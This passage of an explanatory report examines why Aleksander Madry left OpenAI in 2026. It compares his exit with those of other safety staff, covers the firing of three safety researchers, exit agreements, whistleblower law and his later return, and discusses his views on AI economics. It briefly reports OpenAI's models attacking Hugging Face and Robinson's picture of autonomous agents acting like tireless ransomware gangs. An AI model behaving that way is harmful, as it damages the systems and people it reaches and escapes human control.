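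| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of Superalignment | He disagreed with leaders about priorities | Yes | Anthropic |
| John Schulman, August 2024 | Head of alignment science | To focus on alignment and hands-on research | No | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | To research and publish more freely | Mildly, then more strongly | Independent policy research |
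| Steven Adler, November 2024 | Safety researcher | None given directly, but he said the pace of AI terrified him | Yes, later | Independent research and writing |
| Aleksander Madry, May 2026 | Reasoning researcher; head of preparedness until July 2024 | To work on AI and the economy | No | A new venture |
| Joshua Achiam, July 2026 | Chief futurist | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Head of transparency for safety systems | OpenAI's culture left too little room for care | Yes | Unclear |

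Six of the eight people other than Madry have criticised OpenAI, but the table probably overstates how common criticism is, because a safety researcher's quiet move to a university usually gets less news coverage than an angry exit. The table also omits Weng, Candela and Heidecke.

Someone's next job can be better evidence of why they left than their farewell post, because changing careers is harder than writing something polite. Leike and Schulman went to a rival to continue their research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Brundage, Kokotajlo and Adler still work on the risks of AI. People who leave because a company neglects safety often keep working on safety, so Madry's move to economics is slight evidence that he didn't leave in protest. It would be stronger evidence if he had still been running Preparedness when he left.

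Schulman's exit is probably the most similar. He also left on good terms for work he preferred, and he wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research. That denial is stronger evidence than a warm tone, since someone who was worried could have left it out.

### Leike's complaint about priorities

Leike and Sutskever announced their resignations within hours of each other in May 2024. A few days later, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and that they had reached a breaking point. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered his criticism the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

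Altman replied that he was sad to see Leike leave and that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, Altman and Brockman defended the company's record and said there was no proven playbook for developing AGI. Neither reply addressed Leike's complaint about computing power, although it was the easiest of his criticisms to check. Fortune later reported that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it promised Superalignment, which supports his complaint.

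Leike's exit was a clear protest. He gave his reasons within days, made at least one factual claim that others could investigate, and was doing similar work at Anthropic before the end of the month.

### Brundage's friendlier exit

Brundage, who led the AGI readiness team, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He wanted more time for his own research, more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish.

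He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The company told reporters it fully supported his decision and looked forward to learning from his work.

Brundage left on friendly terms even though he was seriously worried. His criticism later became sharper, and in March 2025 he accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, an early language model that it had released in stages as a precaution.

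Adler also waited before speaking publicly. He left in mid-November 2024 but did not announce it until late January, when Fortune (2025) covered his warning that AI labs were taking a "very risky gamble". In April, five months after leaving, he complained that OpenAI was quietly cutting its safety commitments. Madry had been silent for a little over six months by early December 2026, so he could still follow the same pattern.

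### Achiam's criticism from inside and outside

Joshua Achiam ran OpenAI's mission alignment team, which OpenAI created in September 2024 and broke up in February 2026. He then became the company's chief futurist and left in July.

He had already criticised OpenAI while working there. In October 2025, after the company sent subpoenas to small non-profits that had opposed its plans, he wrote on X that this "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He stayed for another nine months, so at least one senior employee could criticise OpenAI publicly without having to leave, and resignations aren't the only sign of disagreement to look for. Madry has no comparable record of public criticism.

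### Robinson's case against the culture

Of these people, David Robinson had the closest connection to Madry's old work. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, so he arrived at about the same time as Madry.

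Robinson explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports.

Robinson objected in particular to the optimistic habit of fixing problems once they appear. That often works for ordinary software, but an AI agent acting on its own could do great damage before anyone steps in. He pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face and asked readers to imagine agents behaving like ransomware gangs that never sleep, locking hospitals out of their own systems.

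He thinks AI companies need a culture like that of a nuclear power plant or busy airport, where several layers of protection stop one human mistake from becoming a disaster. He also thinks they need a new science of controlling autonomous agents, and that regulation alone won't be enough.

OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could have cited better evidence, since in the preceding weeks it had cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models. These decisions show that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay, but they only partly answer Robinson, who was also worried about what people miss when they are in a hurry.

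Some readers doubted Robinson's motives. Someone on X suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. That information would be useful, but it has little bearing on whether he is right about the culture.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff at about the time Robinson left: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Their firings are little help in understanding why people resign, but they are relevant to what safety staff feel able to say.

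The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. It reported that OpenAI had accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI said in a statement that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

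The three replied on 8 October in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate explanation for each case:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them.
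- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

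Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face attack when it spoke to Fortune, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denied this on 9 October, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company again gave no details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

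The accounts are hard to reconcile because OpenAI has made one general accusation against three people who describe different events. Wang's explanation involves an internal email account and no outside organisation. If it is complete, the Journal's description doesn't fit her case. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish for legal or privacy reasons, and the three have an interest in making their own conduct look good.

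Achiam took a position between the two sides. He wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that it mattered a great deal what kind of information OpenAI was accusing them of mishandling. He was right to focus on this, because giving METR the commercial details of a new model would be very different from giving it facts it needed for the investigation.

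In the letter, the three also respond to rumours inside the company. They deny leaking a story about Astra to The Information, and say it damaged their own work. They say OpenAI never asked them about an alleged leak of a memo to the board. They worry that OpenAI will use the firings to reduce METR's access, even though Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators access like that of employees.

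They asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside safety groups. That would be worth doing whoever is right about the firings, because employees who cannot tell what the rules allow may share nothing.

Madry had worked with all three. They started a 2025 position paper on using models' written reasoning as a safety check, and he was one of its many authors. He announced his exit more than four months before the firings, so the firings cannot explain why he left or why his farewell was friendly.

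### What leavers are free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the same day Leike explained his resignation. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and his signature.

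Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it was removing the clause from its standard exit papers and releasing them from the agreements. The only exceptions were mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

Former employees must still protect OpenAI's confidential information. They can say that the company is careless, but may not be able to give the technical details that would prove it. They may also own shares in OpenAI, which is preparing to go public, so they have a reason to avoid hurting its reputation even if no contract forbids criticism.

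California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting, with reasonable cause, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company.

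The law has two important limits:

- **Who it covers:** It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. As a reasoning researcher, Madry may not have qualified in 2026, though he almost certainly would have as head of preparedness.
- **Where they can report:** It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the authority to act. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on this list.

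A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people by protecting contractors as well as employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Companies could not make people sign away their rights under it. Like SB 53, it would mainly protect people who report to the authorities or within their company.

Nothing public shows whether a non-disparagement agreement binds Madry. He left two years after OpenAI said it was dropping the clause from its standard exit paperwork, so a routine exit should not have included one, though a senior employee might still negotiate a mutual agreement. His silence is most likely voluntary, but this is an inference from OpenAI's stated policy.

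### Executives who left in the same months

Madry was also one of many senior people who left OpenAI in 2026. Kevin Weil, who ran the company's science programme, and Bill Peebles, who led its video generator, Sora, left in the spring as OpenAI cut back projects outside its main business. In August, when the company was planning to sell shares to the public, news came that Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, was leaving.

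None of these three worked on safety. Their exits suggest that some senior people left OpenAI that year for reasons other than safety concerns. A company preparing to go public tends to simplify its structure and drop side projects, which leaves some executives without the job they wanted.

This comparison can't show whether safety staff left more often than other staff, because OpenAI does not publish how many senior people worked in each part of the company or how many of them left.

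### How much a friendly farewell tells us

A friendly farewell is weak evidence that someone left happy, because worried people often write one too. Sutskever, for example, voted to remove Altman as chief executive, but when he left six months later, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

The effect is easy to calculate with some numbers. **The figures below are invented**, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 1,000 senior people leave AI companies, 300 of them mainly because of safety. Suppose also that 80% of those 300 write a friendly farewell, compared with 95% of everyone else:

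| | Left over safety | Left for other reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a friendly farewell | 240 | 665 | 905 |
| Did not | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| **All leavers** | **300** | **700** | **1,000** |

Before reading the farewell, we would put the chance that someone left over safety at 30%. A friendly farewell lowers that chance only slightly, to 240 out of 905, or about 27%.

Without a friendly farewell, the chance rises to 60 out of 95, or about 63%. A hostile or missing farewell is much more informative than a warm one, which is why we can learn a lot about Leike's reasons from his posts but very little about Madry's from his.

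The result depends on how much less often worried people write friendly farewells than everyone else does. If only 20% of worried people wrote one, a friendly farewell would reduce the chance that its writer was worried from 30% to about 8%. If a contract or the value of their shares led worried people to write them as often as everyone else, the chance would stay at 30%.

The starting figure of 30% should probably be lower for Madry than for someone leaving a safety job. His long stay at OpenAI after losing his safety post and his move to a different subject are better evidence than the tone of his farewell.

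### Why the losses may matter anyway

Some people think the larger problem is the loss of experienced staff, whatever each person's motive for leaving. If a hospital lost most of its senior surgeons in two years, patients would have reason to worry even if every surgeon had left for a better job. OpenAI's safety work also depends on experienced people, who know why a test exists and are confident enough to object when a launch date is too soon.

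Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left that year. He could not speak for all of them, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI's risks.

Of the five staff members OpenAI named to its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, at least three (Schulman, Weng and Madry) had left within two years. Robinson then left while OpenAI was rewriting the framework he had helped to draft, so those writing the new version may have to work out for themselves why he and his colleagues made some of their choices.

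PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* found that people leaving OpenAI often mentioned changes in the company's culture and too little investment in safety. After Robinson resigned, the Cornell researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) wrote that when someone so pragmatic decides he can't solve a problem from the inside, others should take notice and act. Matias knows and admires Robinson, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his point doesn't depend on the views of others who left.

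The departures are somewhat less worrying because OpenAI can hire replacements, as it did when it recruited Scandinaro from Anthropic, and because people who leave may do more good elsewhere. Brundage, for example, can now criticise the whole industry more freely. But an expert who moves to Anthropic or a non-profit can no longer question OpenAI's next launch from the inside, and a new employee needs time to earn the same influence.

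The concern about repeated losses is convincing for OpenAI as a whole, but it applies more to Madry's reassignment than to his resignation, because by May 2026 the safety side was losing only an experienced colleague who could still have given advice.

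## What does he plan to do about AI and the economy?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a company, institute, funding or paper from Madry's plan to work on AI and the economy. He had also returned to OpenAI to work on safety.

### His return to OpenAI

News of Madry's return to OpenAI came out in Poland on 1 November 2026, a little over five months after his farewell. Money.pl's *Polak wraca do giganta AI. "To czas daleko idącej ostrożności"* (2026) reported that he was returning to deal with the dangers of AI alongside Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. A week later, WP Wiadomości's *Prof. Mądry o sztucznej inteligencji. "Żarty się skończyły"* (2026) said he had recently gone back to look after the safety of the most powerful models.

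Both outlets belong to the same media group, Wirtualna Polska, so they don't independently confirm each other. But Madry was a guest on two of the group's interview programmes that month, and they probably didn't both get his employer wrong. The exact date of his return is unclear.

It is also unclear what authority he has. He is working on the subject he was moved away from in July 2024, but he may not have his old job back. He may, for example, report to Saachi Jain, as OpenAI's other leaders of this work did in August, or work separately as an adviser to Pachocki.

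Pachocki, who had resigned alongside Madry in 2023, was also worried. His September 2026 essay "An Alien Mind" argued that the risks of faster AI development were growing and that neither the industry nor governments were ready, Fortune (2026) reported. Money.pl's second story about Madry's return, *"Nikt nie jest przygotowany". Polak wrócił do OpenAI i ostrzega* (2026), takes the quotation in its headline, "Nobody is prepared", from Pachocki's essay, although a quick reader could easily attribute it to Madry.

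OpenAI had good reasons to want an experienced safety researcher that autumn. Its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. Madry may have returned because of these events, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

His return is better evidence of why he left in May than his friendly farewell was. Someone who had left because he didn't trust OpenAI with safety would probably not go back within six months to do safety work there. He could have changed his mind, or thought he could do more good from the inside, but it now looks even less likely that he left in protest.

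He may have dropped the economics project or only postponed it. If he takes it up again while working for OpenAI, he will be studying the effects of his own employer's products.

### What he has said since

Madry talked about the economy in at least one of the November interviews. Money.pl's *"Ktoś straci pieniądze". Polak z OpenAI o ryzyku bańki* ("Someone will lose money". A Pole from OpenAI on the risk of a bubble) (2026) covers his views on whether AI investment is a bubble. According to the article, OpenAI was worth $1.3 trillion at the time, Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion, and investment in AI had reached 3.6% of US GDP.

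That last figure measures what companies are spending rather than what AI has added to the economy. The two can differ widely for years, because a data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later pays enough to use it. A bubble can also form even if AI is extremely useful. Suppose investors buy a company at a price that makes sense only if its profits grow tenfold. If profits grow fivefold, investors can lose money even though the technology has been a great success.

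His comments on mathematics have more to do with jobs. WP Tech's *Prof. Mądry nie ma złudzeń. "Matematyka się skończyła"* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that an AI model had solved several hundred open problems in theoretical computer science, including one he had worked on for years without success. He first assumed that the solution had taken many agents and enormous computing power, but the model had needed only 15 minutes.

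He said he could not imagine mathematicians competing with the models in the next six months or afterwards, and that doing mathematics without AI was now "only a hobby". He compared mathematicians to chess players, who have been unable to beat the best programs for years.

Madry is well placed to judge this, since he won awards for his work on algorithms before moving into machine learning. But the comparison with chess doesn't help much in predicting what will happen to jobs. People still pay to watch strong human players because they enjoy the contest, but universities and companies mostly pay mathematicians for results and teaching. A machine that produces results more cheaply therefore threatens mathematicians' work in a way chess programs never threatened grandmasters.

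It is also hard to generalise from mathematics to the rest of the economy. A proof is unusual because a person or a computer can check it without any information about the circumstances in which it was written. Much other work depends on deciding what is worth doing and noticing when something has gone wrong.

OpenAI's own research shows the difference. According to Fortune, the company said in September that more than half of the tasks its agents completed in four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed over to agents, and people still decided which results to pursue. OpenAI has strong reasons to automate its research and unusually good access to the tools, so most employers were probably further behind. These figures also describe one moment in a field that is changing very quickly.

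### An older interest in AI supply chains

Madry was thinking about the economics of AI before he joined OpenAI. In his March 2023 testimony to a House subcommittee, he argued that few companies would be able to build the largest AI systems, because of the money and specialised skills required, and many others would build their products on top of those systems. He called this an AI supply chain, and he and his colleagues at MIT later wrote more about it.

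The main worry is that a problem at the top of the chain can reach everyone below it. For example, ten companies might each sell accounting software to 1,000 small businesses, all using the same AI model to read invoices. If the model's developer released an update that made it record refunds as payments, all 10,000 businesses would have incorrect accounts, although none of them bought anything from the developer and many might not know which model their software uses.

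Suppose that any model has a 1% chance of developing such a fault in a given month. The expected number of affected businesses is the same whether the ten software companies share one model or use ten different ones:

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses affected in an average month | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that all 10,000 are affected in the same month | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 100 |

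The calculation for separate models assumes that their faults are unrelated, which is optimistic if developers train them on similar data. Even so, sharing a model replaces frequent small problems with a rare large one. That is worse if, for example, there are only enough accountants to correct a few hundred sets of books at a time.

Price increases can pass down the chain in the same way. If the developer doubles what it charges, a software company can switch to another model, accept lower profits or charge its customers more. Switching may not help much with only a few developers to choose from.

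A good counterargument is that a large developer can afford better testing than ten small ones, so a shared model might be much less likely to fail. One model is also quicker to fix than ten. Whether concentration is dangerous overall depends on how much safer the shared model is and how easily the companies using it can switch when it fails.

### Why this was not part of his old job

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted under Madry counted hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as a catastrophe. The team would have looked for a model that could help someone attack a bank, but none of the framework's four categories measured job losses, dependence on a few suppliers, or whether a model could do the work of the bank's staff.

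Job losses could easily be large enough to matter on that scale. If five million people lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $300 billion in annual wages. The economy as a whole would not necessarily lose that much, because employers would save the money and might lower their prices, and many of those people would find other work. But the job losses would be a serious problem for the workers even if total output went up.

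The current framework, from April 2025, is even less suited to this. It tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. Job losses usually build up over months or years, and governments can respond with benefits, retraining or taxes. There is a reasonable case for leaving job losses out, since a test before release can show what a model can do but not how many employers will use it to replace people. Studying that would require data on wages, hiring and prices, which is closer to the work Madry said in May he wanted to do.
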